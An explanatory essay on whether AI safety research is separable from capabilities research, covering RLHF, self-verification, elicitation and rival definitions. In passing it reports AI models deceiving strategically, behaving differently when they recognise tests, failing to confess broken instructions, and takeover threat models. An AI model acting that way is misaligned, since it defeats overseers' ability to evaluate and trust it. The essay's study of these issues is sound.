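# Whether AI safety research can be separated from AI capabilities research, and whether the safety label is a way to raise money

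## What do "safety research" and "capabilities research" mean?

AI safety research aims to reduce the harm that AI systems may cause, and capabilities research aims to make them able to do more, or to do it better or more cheaply. Researchers disagree about whether these are separate activities. Some think both depend on understanding how AI systems behave, so nobody can do one without doing the other. Others think the distinction is real but imprecise, and critics reply that it survives mainly because the word "safety" attracts money. Whether people profit from the distinction is a separate question from whether it is sound, because people can profit from a sound distinction or believe in an unsound one without profiting.

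Two projects from the end of 2025 show how similar safety research and capabilities research can be. The Chinese company DeepSeek wanted a language model that could write mathematical proofs. Developers usually train models on mathematics by rewarding correct final answers. This works poorly for proofs because they often have no final number to check, and because bad reasoning can lead to a right answer. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) therefore trained one model to list a proof's faults and grade it 0, 0.5 or 1. They then trained a second model to write proofs and critique its own work. About three quarters of the reward depended on the proof and one quarter on the critique, so a flawed proof earned more with an honest critique than with a false claim of success. With many attempts and revisions per problem, the finished model reached gold-medal level on the 2025 International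 Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate contest in which the best human score was 90. Shao and colleagues presented the method as a way to make AI more capable at mathematics.

In December 2025 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced a fairly similar project as safety work. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that follows its answer with a report on where the answer broke instructions or took shortcuts. In tests built to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and then failed to report it in 4.4 percent of cases. Both companies rewarded a model for admitting its mistakes, but their different purposes led to a small difference in design. DeepSeek put the critique and the proof into one reward because it wanted better proofs. OpenAI wanted a truthful report even when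 the answer was bad, so it scored the report on honesty alone and kept that score separate from the reward for the answer.

OpenAI had earlier put both labels on a single project. *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) reported that rewarding each correct step of reasoning, and not just the final answer, gave the best results to date on a set of competition problems. It also claimed an "alignment benefit", since the model learned to reason in steps that people had approved. Safer methods sometimes reduce performance, and researchers call that loss an alignment tax. OpenAI wrote that the tax was negative in this case, at least in mathematics.

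The choice of label has consequences outside the laboratory. *What Is AI Safety?*, by the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), points out that the borders of a research field affect what its members read, whom they work with and which of them politicians consult as experts, and that these effects grow once funding bodies and university departments are organised around those borders. A researcher with a self-checking model may find that one description of it suits a charity worried about AI risk and another a product team.

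### The basic terms

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend. In *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, David Krueger uses GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, to explain how alignment differs from capability. GPT-3 could translate, since it would correctly continue a list of English fruit names paired with their French equivalents. But it would not reliably follow a plain instruction to translate, because it had been trained only to predict the next word. Developers then turned this existing ability into a usable product with alignment techniques, chiefly reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers.

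Krueger, a machine-learning researcher who has worked on extinction risk for years, complains that the meaning of "alignment" has since become too loose. Many researchers now use the word for anything that gets a model to do what people want, although a model can also fail because it lacks the ability. He also distinguishes an AI that behaves as its user intends from one that acts on its user's values, a distinction that matters far more once people let the AI act unsupervised. He thinks safety requires more than alignment, because somebody still has to establish that a given system is trustworthy, and a company or a faction can use a perfectly obedient system against everyone else.

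A capabilities externality is a gain in general capability that results from safety work. The term comes from Hendrycks and Mazeika's *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), which uses truthfulness as one example. A developer can make a model more truthful by making it more accurate, which raises its general capability. The developer can also improve the model's calibration, so that its stated confidence matches how often it is right, or its honesty, so that it asserts only what it holds to be true. Hendrycks and Mazeika advise safety researchers to work on calibration and honesty. They do not treat capability as bad in itself, because a more capable model can avoid accidents more easily, though it can also do more damage. Capabilities work can also improve safety. Pretraining, the long first stage of training on large amounts of data, makes models more accurate and often more robust to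 unusual inputs.

Differential progress means advancing protective knowledge faster than dangerous knowledge. A researcher can meet this standard while speeding up both, even if each advances the other, so the two don't have to be fully separate. In Hendrycks and Mazeika's data on image classifiers, more accurate models were generally better at anomaly detection (spotting inputs unlike anything in their training), but some methods improved detection without changing accuracy much. The textbook unit *Safety and General Capabilities* gives a more demanding definition, in which developers speed up safety features and also slow down dangerous ones.

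A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, so last year's frontier model may be an ordinary one today.

### How "AI safety" became the name

The phrase "AI safety" spread around 2015. Krueger's *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one* describes its adoption as an effort to make concern about human extinction respectable. He says people with that concern widened the term to include things like keeping self-driving cars from crashing. Krueger belonged to the community he describes and was later a founding research director at the UK's AI Safety Institute.

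Documents from the time fit his account fairly well. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) set out the research agenda behind an open letter that collected more than 8,000 signatures. The paper called for research "not only on making AI more capable" but also on maximising its benefit to society, which is already close to the modern contrast. It began with short-term priorities, including unemployment, privacy and legal liability for self-driving cars, and then turned to machines that might outperform people at most mental tasks. A year after the letter, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), by researchers at Google, OpenAI and two universities, presented safety as the prevention of accidents in ordinary machine learning. Its running example was an office-cleaning robot that might knock over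 a vase to save time, or switch off its own vision so that it would see no mess. The paper said that accidents could be discussed productively without invoking extreme scenarios about superintelligent machines.

None of this proves the motive, since researchers who wanted respectability would have written much the same papers as researchers who wanted tractable problems. Krueger's account of the motive is his own view of events. Amodei and colleagues gave a different reason, which was that talk of extreme scenarios tends towards speculation without precision. Russell and colleagues openly discussed the long-term worry, and defended modest spending on it by comparing that spending to home insurance.

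Krueger reports that some of the people who had wanted the broad meaning later popularised the term "existential safety" to recover the narrower one, because researchers with no interest in extinction had begun to call their work AI safety. People also used "alignment" for the narrower sense until chatbot makers adopted the word. He recalls a recent conversation with a researcher who did "alignment, not that crazy safety stuff", and remarks that five years ago the same person might have said the opposite. Political hostility to the word "safety" in the United States has since led some organisations to speak of "AI security".

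### Rival definitions

Harding and Kirk-Giannini want to keep the broad meaning. Under their "Safety Conception", a project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI systems. Work on bias, misinformation and loss of privacy then counts as safety research, as does work on catastrophe. They think most safety researchers would accept this definition if asked, but many work with a narrower idea, either that the field concerns catastrophes from future systems or that it is a branch of safety engineering.

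They have two arguments against narrowing the definition. The first is that narrower definitions split up work that belongs together, since a language model produces hate speech and bomb-making instructions for the same reason, which is that its training data contained both. The second is that a field that ranks projects purely by the harm they would prevent should prevent more harm than one that rules some projects out beforehand, and work on catastrophes will still get priority if it deserves it. This assumes that the field can estimate how much harm a project would prevent, which safety researchers disagree about.

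Harding and Kirk-Giannini drew up the Safety Conception to settle which harms count, and it is less useful for separating safety from capabilities. It excludes some work, such as research on who may legitimately hold power over AI, or on technology that would help people flourish. It classifies research by its aim, so OpenAI's confessions count as safety research and DeepSeek's proof-writer does not. Step-by-step rewards may belong to both fields, an overlap that Harding and Kirk-Giannini expressly allow. Aims are also easy to claim. A company that builds a larger model to study its dangers would be doing safety research by this definition, but a scientist who studies neural networks out of curiosity would not, however useful the findings.

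Research can also be classified by its measured results instead of the researcher's intentions. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) restricts AI safety to research goals that are empirically separable from general capability, so that a developer cannot score well on them merely by building a stronger model.

Richard Ngo, who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, doubts that either approach can sort individual projects. In *Defining alignment research* (2024), he argues that "alignment" and "capabilities" primarily describe AIs, meaning what a system is trying to do and what it is able to do. He thinks the words are a poor fit for research because research has unforeseen effects. Darwin, for example, studied barnacles and finches and arrived at principles that apply to all living things. Ngo also lists alignment projects that could advance capabilities. OpenAI's *LLM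 Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), for instance, presented fault-finding models as a form of scalable oversight, meaning methods that help people judge AI output they can no longer assess unaided. The same models could also clean up the data used to make the next system stronger. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained model, may help researchers get more capable behaviour from the model as well as inspect it.

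Ngo also objects that alignment researchers disagree about which effects are good, since those who expect alignment to be very hard think most existing work is useless or harmful. He adds that most machine-learning research improves performance on some narrow task without generalising far, so he counts it as neither alignment nor capabilities research and calls it applications research. This weakens popular comparisons between the number of alignment researchers and the number of all other researchers in the field.

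He does not give up on the words, however. He proposes to sort research by its approach, along two scales. One runs from improving a model's average performance to preventing its worst behaviour. The other runs from engineering, through the study of behaviour, to the study of a model's internal workings. His examples, with short glosses added, are these:

| | Average case | Pessimistic case | Worst case |
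|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Scaling (bigger models, more data) | RLHF | Robustness to deliberate attack |
| Science of behaviour | Science of optimisation | Scalable oversight | AI control (containing models that may be untrustworthy) |
| Science of internal workings | Interpretability based on human concepts | Interpretability based on detailed mechanisms | Agent foundations (the mathematical theory of goal-directed agents) |

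Capabilities research lies near the top left and alignment research near the bottom right. Ngo admits that where he places each field is subjective. A commenter on his post added that a researcher can examine a model's internals and still learn nothing deep, for example by finding that some adjustment raises performance. The scheme puts scalable oversight, the field most similar to the self-checking projects, in the exact middle. That seems right, but it won't help a funder decide whether to support a project.

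### Four meanings of "inseparable"

People who call safety and capabilities research inseparable may mean that no definition divides the two, that both use the same techniques, that advances in one bring about advances in the other, or that the same researchers and firms do both. Each of these claims can be true while another is false, but people often switch between them when arguing.

Two research goals can differ in meaning even when work on one also advances the other. Accuracy on mathematics problems and reasoning that people endorse are different things, but OpenAI's step-by-step rewards improved both. Ngo's table puts agent foundations in the opposite corner from scaling, but the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that pursued agent foundations for the sake of safety, kept some of its work secret for fear of advancing capabilities. A vague border between two kinds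 of research also doesn't show that there is no difference between them.

In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three small Qwen2.5 models in two separate runs each, with the same algorithm and the same collection of mathematics problems. One run rewarded only correct solutions, and the other rewarded only correct judgments of whether the model's own solutions were right. The models trained to check solved problems about as well as those trained to solve. Training to check gave slightly higher average accuracy over six tests for the two smaller models and slightly lower accuracy for the largest (38.4 against 38.9 percent). The largest model also wrote only about a quarter as much text per problem when trained to check.

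Learning to solve problems generally did much less to improve checking. When Chen and colleagues had the models judge another system's solutions, training to solve had raised the smallest model's accuracy by 0.4 points, compared with 16.7 for training to check, and had lowered the middle model's by 4.6. The largest model was an exception, gaining 4.4 points from learning to solve and 5.0 from learning to check. These are small models, and checking mathematics is at best a stand-in for safety work. Still, the two training methods were nearly identical, and in two of the three models the benefit went mostly from checking to solving. If safety research in general behaved like this, it would improve capabilities while capabilities research did little for safety, which would count against the expectation that smarter models automatically become safer.

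The claim about people is also independent of the others. OpenAI built the confessions system with the same staff, model and kind of training that it uses for its products, yet the confession's score never enters the reward for the answer. One network produces both outputs, so training the confessions could have some effect on the answers, but researchers would have to measure that effect and could not infer it from who did the work. Moving safety researchers out of the companies would not stop their results from spreading, either. *Safety isn't safety without a social model* argues that even a technical advance in safety helps or harms depending on who receives it and what they do with it.

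Most of the current disagreement is about whether safety work also improves general capabilities, and by how much. Some researchers hope that AI systems will soon take over much of alignment research, and want to improve the skills this would require, such as philosophical reasoning. *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* (2026), a post on the web forum LessWrong, objects that weakness in these skills holds back every kind of AI research, so improving them would speed up all of it. It cites the discovery that simply telling a model to think step by step improved its work on many unrelated tasks. A critic who builds training data for such skills replied that these wide effects are exceptions. The critic gave the example of someone who speaks Ainu, an endangered language of Japan, who could make models much better at Ainu without making them any better at debating ethics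 in English. The critic grants that the spillover into general capability is probably not zero, but expects it to be small compared with what AI companies already spend on pursuing that capability directly.

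## Why would studying an AI system's dangers require the same work as improving it?

People who think safety and capabilities research are inseparable usually give one of three arguments. The arguments have different premises, so a good answer to one may not answer the others.

### 1. The argument from understanding

Predicting what an AI system may do wrong requires knowing how it works and what it can do. Anyone with that knowledge can also use it to improve the system. If both claims are true, research into a system's dangers always produces knowledge that helps to improve it.

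Dangerous-capability testing is the clearest example. Before a company releases a model, its testers may want to know whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Simply asking the model is a poor test, because a model that fails a bare question may succeed with a better prompt, a web browser or some extra training. Testers call the work of drawing out a model's best performance "elicitation". *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers, points out that a claim about what a model can do applies only to one test set-up unless the elicitation is described.

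Testers who don't try hard enough will miss dangerous behaviour. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities from an international conference of AI scientists, mentions a model that gave bomb-making instructions to people who asked in Morse code. Researchers discovered this only after the model's release. The 2026 edition (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues) explains that such surprises are common because the worst behaviour testers find is only a lower bound on the worst the model could do, so tests tend to understate the danger.

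Testers try to bring out a model's full abilities, a process called elicitation, with the same methods that developers use to build better products. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's safety framework, which describes elicitation as "applying capability enhancing techniques". The framework's examples include further training on the ability being tested, better prompts, teams of AI agents, and whatever tools will maximise the model's performance.

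OpenAI took this approach before it released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and retrain. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained gpt-oss to be "as capable as possible" in biology and cybersecurity. They collected tasks related to creating biological threats and trained the model on them with access to the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it on hacking puzzles called capture-the-flag challenges. A company that wanted to sell a biology assistant or a hacking tool could have used much the same procedure. Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than o3, an OpenAI model that was below the company's "High" danger level in both fields. At biology, gpt-oss was perhaps slightly better than other downloadable models. OpenAI gave these results as part of its reason for releasing gpt-oss.

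Safety researchers and product developers can use the same method and judge the result differently, however. Wallace and colleagues wanted to know how dangerous a retrained gpt-oss would be, so "less capable than o3" was a useful answer, though a product team would have counted it as a failure. According to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), mainstream AI research shows what a system can do and tries to improve its average performance, while alignment research has to show what nobody can make the system do, even in the worst case. A safety researcher therefore learns less from a benchmark score of 99.9 percent than from the 0.1 percent of cases in which the system failed. This distinction fits safety guarantees better than elicitation, since a tester who gets a model to plan a cyberattack has shown what the model can do. Product developers also want to know where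 their systems fail.

Safety researchers can also learn about advances in capability without producing them. *Capabilities ∩ alignment research*, an online list of topics that serve both capabilities and safety research, explains why they need to follow these advances. A model that handles images as well as text needs new tests of factual accuracy, one that accepts long documents can be attacked in new ways, and a change in a model's internal design may require new interpretability methods. A researcher could learn much of this by reading or by testing models that other people have built, although the list also recommends hands-on experience with the newest models.

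Experts' decisions about what to share show how they separate safety research from capabilities research in practice. Song and colleagues look for safety research that competing companies and countries could share in their own interest, much as Boeing and Airbus share safety information while competing for customers. They suggest that a government that discovers a new system could help criminals may want to warn other governments, so that all of them can prepare. But they caution that techniques for drawing more dangerous abilities out of a system, as opposed to testing it, "could be sensitive to share". They thereby accept the argument from understanding for one kind of safety research. Testing is also hard to separate from drawing out dangerous abilities, because Wallace and colleagues could not have tested gpt-oss properly without first making it more dangerous.

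The corresponding passage in the 2026 edition omits the warning. Bengio and colleagues call better tests of dangerous capabilities a shared global interest that may become critical within months. Their report makes a more general exception for "sensitive intellectual property". Much of what both editions recommend sharing, such as agreed risk thresholds and reports of serious incidents, would do little for anyone's capabilities. The 2026 edition also recommends sharing filters that keep weapons instructions and child abuse material out of training data, and notes that no developer benefits from training on such material.

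Both editions draw on *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, in which Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) compared the risks of rival countries working together on four kinds of safety research. They judged shared protocols and methods for verifying claims about AI systems to be less risky than shared infrastructure and evaluations. For example, a method for proving how much computing power went into training a model probably wouldn't help anyone build a better one, because it only confirms something the developer already knew. But software for running safety experiments could also speed up other experiments.

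The researchers based this ranking on their judgement, not on measurements. It also combines the risk of advancing capabilities with other risks, such as leaking national secrets, a particular worry with tests for knowledge of nuclear or biological weapons. Still, it suggests that the argument from understanding applies strongly to elicitation and hardly at all to some other safety research.

### 2. The argument from the definition of alignment

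If alignment means getting an AI system to do what its designers or users intend, then making a system better at its task also makes it more aligned, because its designers intend it to do that task well. *Alignment and capabilities*, a forum post, gives the example of a chess program. Programmers want it to win, so a version that wins more often is both more capable and closer to what they intended. In the discussion below the post, its writer applies this to language models. GPT-4 gave people answers closer to what they wanted than GPT-3 did, which the writer attributes mainly to greater computing power.

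Researchers often define safety work in a way that also covers improving capability. Song and colleagues explain that scientists don't know what coherent goals or values today's models have, if any, so much current research settles for "ensuring that AI behaves as intended". Under that definition, a chess program that loses has a safety problem, and fixing it means making the program better at chess. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a report on how AI might come to surpass people, suggests that alignment problems may also hold back capability itself, because nobody can make good use of an uncontrollable system. There is commercial evidence for this too, as Bengio and colleagues report that worries about reliability and security are already among the main reasons organisations don't adopt AI agents.

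One commenter answered the chess example with a narrower definition: an AI is aligned if it tries to do what its designer intended it to try to do. By that standard, a weak chess program that tries to win is as aligned as a strong one. The commenter granted that alignment research would be part of capabilities research if "capabilities" meant anything that makes an AI more useful, but thought it would be a very small part. Faster chips, better programming tools and the Transformer, the network design behind modern language models, all made AI more capable without being alignment research. The narrower definition is harder to apply, though, because what a system is trying to do is much harder to observe than what it does.

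A more substantial reply is that some alignment problems may not shrink as systems improve. The same commenter imagined future AIs that learn from built-in rewards, much as people learn from pain and hunger. Nobody knows which rewards would make such an AI honest and kind, and a company could make a lot of money without finding out. The AI could be very competent without being kind, as some human sociopaths are, and it would be profitable for as long as its owner could stop it from pursuing its own interests. The post's writer objected that AI companies try hard to make their chatbots honest and cooperative. The commenter answered that chatbots are a different kind of AI from the imagined ones, and that their good behaviour so far is weak evidence about systems able to start companies or seize power.

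*There’s probably a tradeoff between AI capability and safety* conjectures, without proof, that for almost any goal, and almost any AI that achieves it safely, some unsafe AI would achieve even more of it. For instance, a chess program that took over other people's computers could consider more moves than one that used only its own. A commenter suggested that all systems below some threshold of ability are essentially safe, and that the danger grows above it. If so, chess is a misleading example, because an ordinary chess program is too limited to pursue victory in harmful ways.

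Another commenter on the chess example reserves "alignment" for methods that keep working after AI has become much more capable than people and their organisations. The commenter finds the distinction between alignment and capabilities "not fuzzy at all" in this sense, because researchers are getting good at capabilities and have found alignment much harder. The writer of the post accepts that the difference is fairly clear if alignment means preventing a rogue AI from causing human extinction, but maintains the argument for the everyday sense of the word, in which RLHF and several other techniques appear to have improved both alignment and capability. The argument seems to hold for research on whether systems behave as intended today, but it gives no reason to think that better chess programs will help anyone control a system smarter than its makers.

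### 3. The argument from observed failures

The third argument is that researchers cannot predict from theory how a capable system will fail. They need to study one, and capabilities research produces such systems. Safety research would then depend on capabilities research even if the two had different aims.

The LessWrong post *Confused why a "capabilities research is good for alignment progress" position* asks why people on the forum so rarely discuss this view. Its writer gave up studying AI strategy because every conclusion depended on what advanced AI would look like. The post gives the example of InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model for following instructions, which produced confident-sounding nonsense when it lacked an answer. Several people compared it to a student bluffing through an exam essay. This gave safety researchers a real case of something like deception to study, and product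 developers had a reason to work on the same problem because their customers want correct answers.

The post also argues that capabilities research is probably slower now than it would be in a future with far more computing power. Doing it now might therefore spread progress over a longer period and give safety researchers more time with each kind of system.

In another LessWrong discussion, a commenter argued that capability has to come first because there must be a system before anyone can align it. The commenter compared this to nuclear fusion, where research on safety is inseparable from research on making fusion work. The commenter also worried that if the most concerned fifth of capabilities researchers moved into alignment, the people left building AI would be those who took the dangers least seriously, and guessed that the move would slow AI by only 5 to 10 percent.

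When someone asked whether alignment and capabilities could ever be separated, the commenter retreated to the weaker claim that they would become separate once the field had made more progress. This was before GPT-4 came out, so by the commenter's own standard they may already be separate. The fusion comparison better supports a claim about the order of the work than a claim that the work is the same.

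Newer systems have given researchers more failures to study. Bengio and colleagues report that frontier models now make up fewer facts, but researchers have documented cases of strategic dishonesty, in which a model misleads people to achieve some goal. Some models have also begun to recognise tests and behave differently in them. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, found that one version of Anthropic's Claude mentioned the possibility of being tested so often that the tests could not give reliable evidence of its alignment.

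These cases support the argument, but Bengio and colleagues say researchers had predicted some of the past year's prominent incidents and had known for years how to make them less likely. Market incentives were too weak to prevent the incidents, and more capabilities research would not have changed that.

Commenters on the InstructGPT post doubted that building capable systems teaches researchers much. Developers can improve a model without knowing what goes on inside it, and one commenter thought most capabilities work did this. Another compared it to trying out a new engine and learning only that it ran better or worse than expected. An engineer would learn far more by opening the engine and fitting it with sensors for heat, pressure and friction. The post's writer replied that somebody has to build the engine first. That is true, but it shows only that safety researchers need some capable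 system to study, not that they need the most capable one. One commenter thought safety researchers already had plenty to do with existing language models.

The commenters also disagreed about timing. One argued that faster capabilities research helps only if it makes progress more gradual, and compared it otherwise to putting every alignment researcher to sleep for several years. This commenter expected progress to be sudden whenever it came, because the world probably already had enough computer hardware and lacked only the right algorithms. Another commenter used made-up numbers to illustrate a tradeoff between total research time and time with the relevant kind of AI. Researchers could have ten years to solve the problem but see that kind of AI only in the last two, or they could have six years and see it throughout.

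*Against racing to AGI* (2025), a philosophical paper, argues that faster AI development would do harm even if alignment research depends on progress in frontier AI. If development goes twice as fast, each new generation of systems arrives in half the time, so researchers have half as long to use the current one for safety work. That estimate may be too pessimistic, since researchers can keep studying an old model after its replacement arrives.

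The paper also borrows a model from Joe Carlsmith. An actor's "safety range" is the level of capability it can develop or deploy safely, and its "capability frontier" is the level it has reached so far. The actor is safe only while the safety range is above the frontier. A project can therefore advance safety research and still make matters worse if it raises the frontier more than it raises the safety range.

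In principle, this lets researchers compare projects that help both safety and capabilities. A commenter on *Defining alignment research* similarly accepts that much research is useful for both, but considers some approaches worse choices because they are often enough to advance capabilities and unlikely to be enough to solve alignment. Capabilities projects also differ from one another. Someone replying to the InstructGPT post imagines a huge simulation of evolution that eventually produces an intelligent machine. Success would teach people how to make such a machine but very little about how it worked. The same person points out that published capabilities research adds to what anyone can use to build advanced AI, while private research does so much less. These comparisons don't require a clean border between safety and capabilities, but someone has to estimate each project's effects on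 both.

### Critch on faster AI and a safer world

In *Safety isn't safety without a social model*, AI researcher Andrew Critch argues that advances in technical safety and alignment almost always bring advanced AI closer, because companies use them almost immediately. An AI that does what people want is easier to sell and more useful to the company's own developers. Critch bases this on about fifteen years of following the debate, not on measurements. "Almost always" seems too strong for work such as verifying how much computing power a company has used, but it is plausible for anything that makes a model more obedient or reliable.

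He also argues that safety advances need not make humanity safer. An obedient AI will help its user build an unsafe one, for instance by writing the code. He remarks that people once thought of this as science fiction and that it is now standard practice. Interpretability can speed up development, and a truthful AI will also give true answers to someone working on something dangerous.

Critch thinks faster AI progress can sometimes be good. He was happy that OpenAI released GPT-4 quickly, because it helped the public understand what AI could do. He also mentions the argument that delay could be dangerous, since an advanced AI invented later might have far more computing power available to it. He therefore treats whether research speeds up AI as a separate question from whether it makes people safer.

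*Against racing to AGI* lists five kinds of catastrophe that AI might cause: a takeover by a misaligned AI, misuse of an aligned AI by whoever controls it, a war to stop a rival from getting AI, a gradual breakdown of society, and a slow transfer of power to machines that do as people ask. Solving alignment would directly prevent only the takeover. Bengio and colleagues warn that scalable oversight is not uniquely useful for safety, because developers could also use it to build systems that people cannot reliably monitor.

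Few of these researchers want alignment work to stop. *Position* (2026) warns that alignment methods could serve censors, but rejects a halt because badly aligned systems also do harm. It cites reported suicides involving chatbots and the help criminals could get from models without safeguards. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) treats the effect of alignment research on misuse as an empirical question whose answer may vary by technique. It recommends that technical alignment papers briefly assess whether their methods would make dangerous misuse more likely. It also proposes searching for methods that would prevent an AI takeover without giving anyone fine control over an AI's behaviour, since a malicious owner could use that control to cause a catastrophe.

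## Has research done in the name of safety made AI more capable?

Safety research has clearly made AI more capable in at least one case. RLHF started as safety research and is now an ordinary step in building a chatbot. The other examples people usually give are weaker, for different reasons. All of them raise the same difficulty, because a gain counts as an effect of safety research only if it would not have come at about the same time anyway.

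### RLHF

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to earn the highest score it can, so somebody has to supply a rule for the score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that scrambles an egg. Nobody knows how to define a well-scrambled egg in terms of a robot's sensor readings, and a robot trained on a crude definition may satisfy it and still ruin the egg. The researchers, who worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, connected this problem to the fear that AI systems will pursue objectives that differ from people's.

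Their solution was to learn the score from people. A person watches two clips of the system's behaviour, each a second or two long, and picks the better one. A separate network, the reward model, learns to give clips scores that predict these choices. If clip A has a total score of R(A) and clip B has R(B), the predicted probability that the person prefers A is

exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))).

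Two clips with equal scores have the same predicted chance of being preferred, and a clip that leads by one point has about a 73 percent chance. Chess ratings predict the winner of a game in much the same way. The system then practises to raise its score from the reward model, while people keep comparing new clips. When the researchers instead collected all the comparisons at the start, a system playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and kept up the same rally indefinitely.

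With 700 comparisons, the method nearly matched training on the true score in a set of simulated robot tasks. With 900 comparisons, made in under an hour, it also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a task that had no scoring rule. The method added to AI capabilities from the beginning, because developers could now train systems on tasks for which they had no score. But the basic idea was older. Christiano and colleagues cite more than a dozen earlier papers on learning from human ratings or preferences, and describe their own contribution as scaling the approach up to modern neural networks. They also showed that the comparisons were cheap. Five thousand for an Atari game would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for the computing.

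*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI later applied the method to GPT-3. The researchers hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote examples of good answers for the model to imitate, then ranked different answers to the same prompt. The researchers trained a reward model on the rankings, and trained the language model to give answers that the reward model scored highly. They called the result InstructGPT.

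The contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to answers from GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and their count is a rough measure of its size. When the two models were the same size, the contractors preferred InstructGPT 85 percent of the time, or 71 percent when GPT-3 had a prompt designed to help it follow instructions. The two training runs for the largest InstructGPT used less than 2 percent of the computing used to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' requests, spending more on alignment was more cost-effective than training larger models.

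RLHF mainly changed how much an ordinary user could get out of the model. It did not give the small model the knowledge of a model a hundred times its size. The researchers noticed that GPT-3 could already do things like answer questions about computer code if somebody prompted it carefully enough. On some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation, RLHF at first made GPT-3 worse, a loss known as an alignment tax. The researchers recovered most of the loss by mixing in some of the original next-word training, though the model still lagged on a few tests.

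Some of that change was an improvement in safety. When summarising a text or answering questions about it, InstructGPT made up information about half as often as GPT-3 (21 versus 41 percent). But it also followed harmful instructions more effectively, producing more toxic text than a GPT-3 model of the same size when told to be as biased as possible.

ChatGPT followed in November 2022. In its launch post, OpenAI (2022) described it as a sibling of InstructGPT, trained with the same methods on slightly different data, including conversations in which contractors played both the user and the assistant. The underlying model had finished its main training early that year. One bank estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users two months after its release. Google and Microsoft were soon competing to release their own chatbots.

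#### Would it have happened anyway?

Paul Christiano, first author on the 2017 paper, defended his work on RLHF in a 2023 post on the Alignment Forum. He had meant it as a first step towards supervising systems whose work people can't easily judge. In a later footnote, he guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020 had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent during those years. That might have brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

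Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disagreed in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He considered RLHF almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and thought ChatGPT's success had about the same effect as $10 billion of extra investment in capabilities. He also doubted that others were about to do the same, because he knew of no capabilities-focused lab with its own RLHF system except Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded.

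Christiano replied that people had underestimated language models since GPT-3, and that a free and convenient chat window corrected the mistake. Something would have corrected it before long, probably the release of GPT-4. He thought a model trained only to imitate good conversations would have had a very similar effect. As they argued, the two men gave rough numbers:

| Who | What they imagine removing from history | How much sooner it made advanced AI arrive |
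|---|---|---|
| Christiano | His own work on RLHF and early language models, 2017–2020 | Perhaps a few days |
| Christiano | The release of ChatGPT | 1 to 4 weeks |
| Habryka | The release of ChatGPT | 8 to 16 weeks |

These figures are guesses, and the top row covers a different question from the other two. Habryka credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact, which would make RLHF's share at least four to eight weeks. Habryka's estimate is therefore much larger than Christiano's, but both are small compared with the years that separate most forecasts of advanced AI. Habryka also worried that ChatGPT drew large and less careful companies into the race, an effect the table leaves out.

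The closest thing to an experiment is a comparison of two models that OpenAI released in 2022. It trained text-davinci-002 to imitate the answers that human reviewers had rated highest, and text-davinci-003 with a reward model. Christiano had seen direct comparisons in which the second was only modestly better. One commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* had run small Turing tests on the first model, with unimpressive results, and immediately found ChatGPT much better at conversation. Others warned that OpenAI might also have changed the training data. One of them added that some people call both methods RLHF, since both rely on human ratings. If both count as RLHF, comparing the models can't show what would have happened without it.

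InstructGPT provides somewhat cleaner evidence. OpenAI's contractors preferred it about 73 percent of the time to a version trained only on written demonstrations. That is a substantial advantage, but smaller than its 85 percent against plain GPT-3, so imitation alone probably produced a good part of the improvement. Habryka later took the notoriously hostile replies of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, launched in February 2023, as a sign that the best alternative to RLHF was not good enough to sell. His inference relied on another forum user's guess about how Microsoft had trained the chatbot.

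There is some evidence on each side about whether someone else would have done the work. DeepMind published Sparrow, a chatbot trained on human feedback, two months before ChatGPT appeared. But one of Sparrow's senior authors, Geoffrey Irving, had earlier led OpenAI's first RLHF project on language models. Christiano argued that John Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT, would have done this or something equally good anyway, and Habryka answered that Schulman was himself motivated by safety. Christiano has also recalled that before 2017 most machine-learning researchers he spoke to thought training on expensive human judgements was impractical. If so, his paper probably led to the method being adopted sooner, even if somebody would have developed it eventually.

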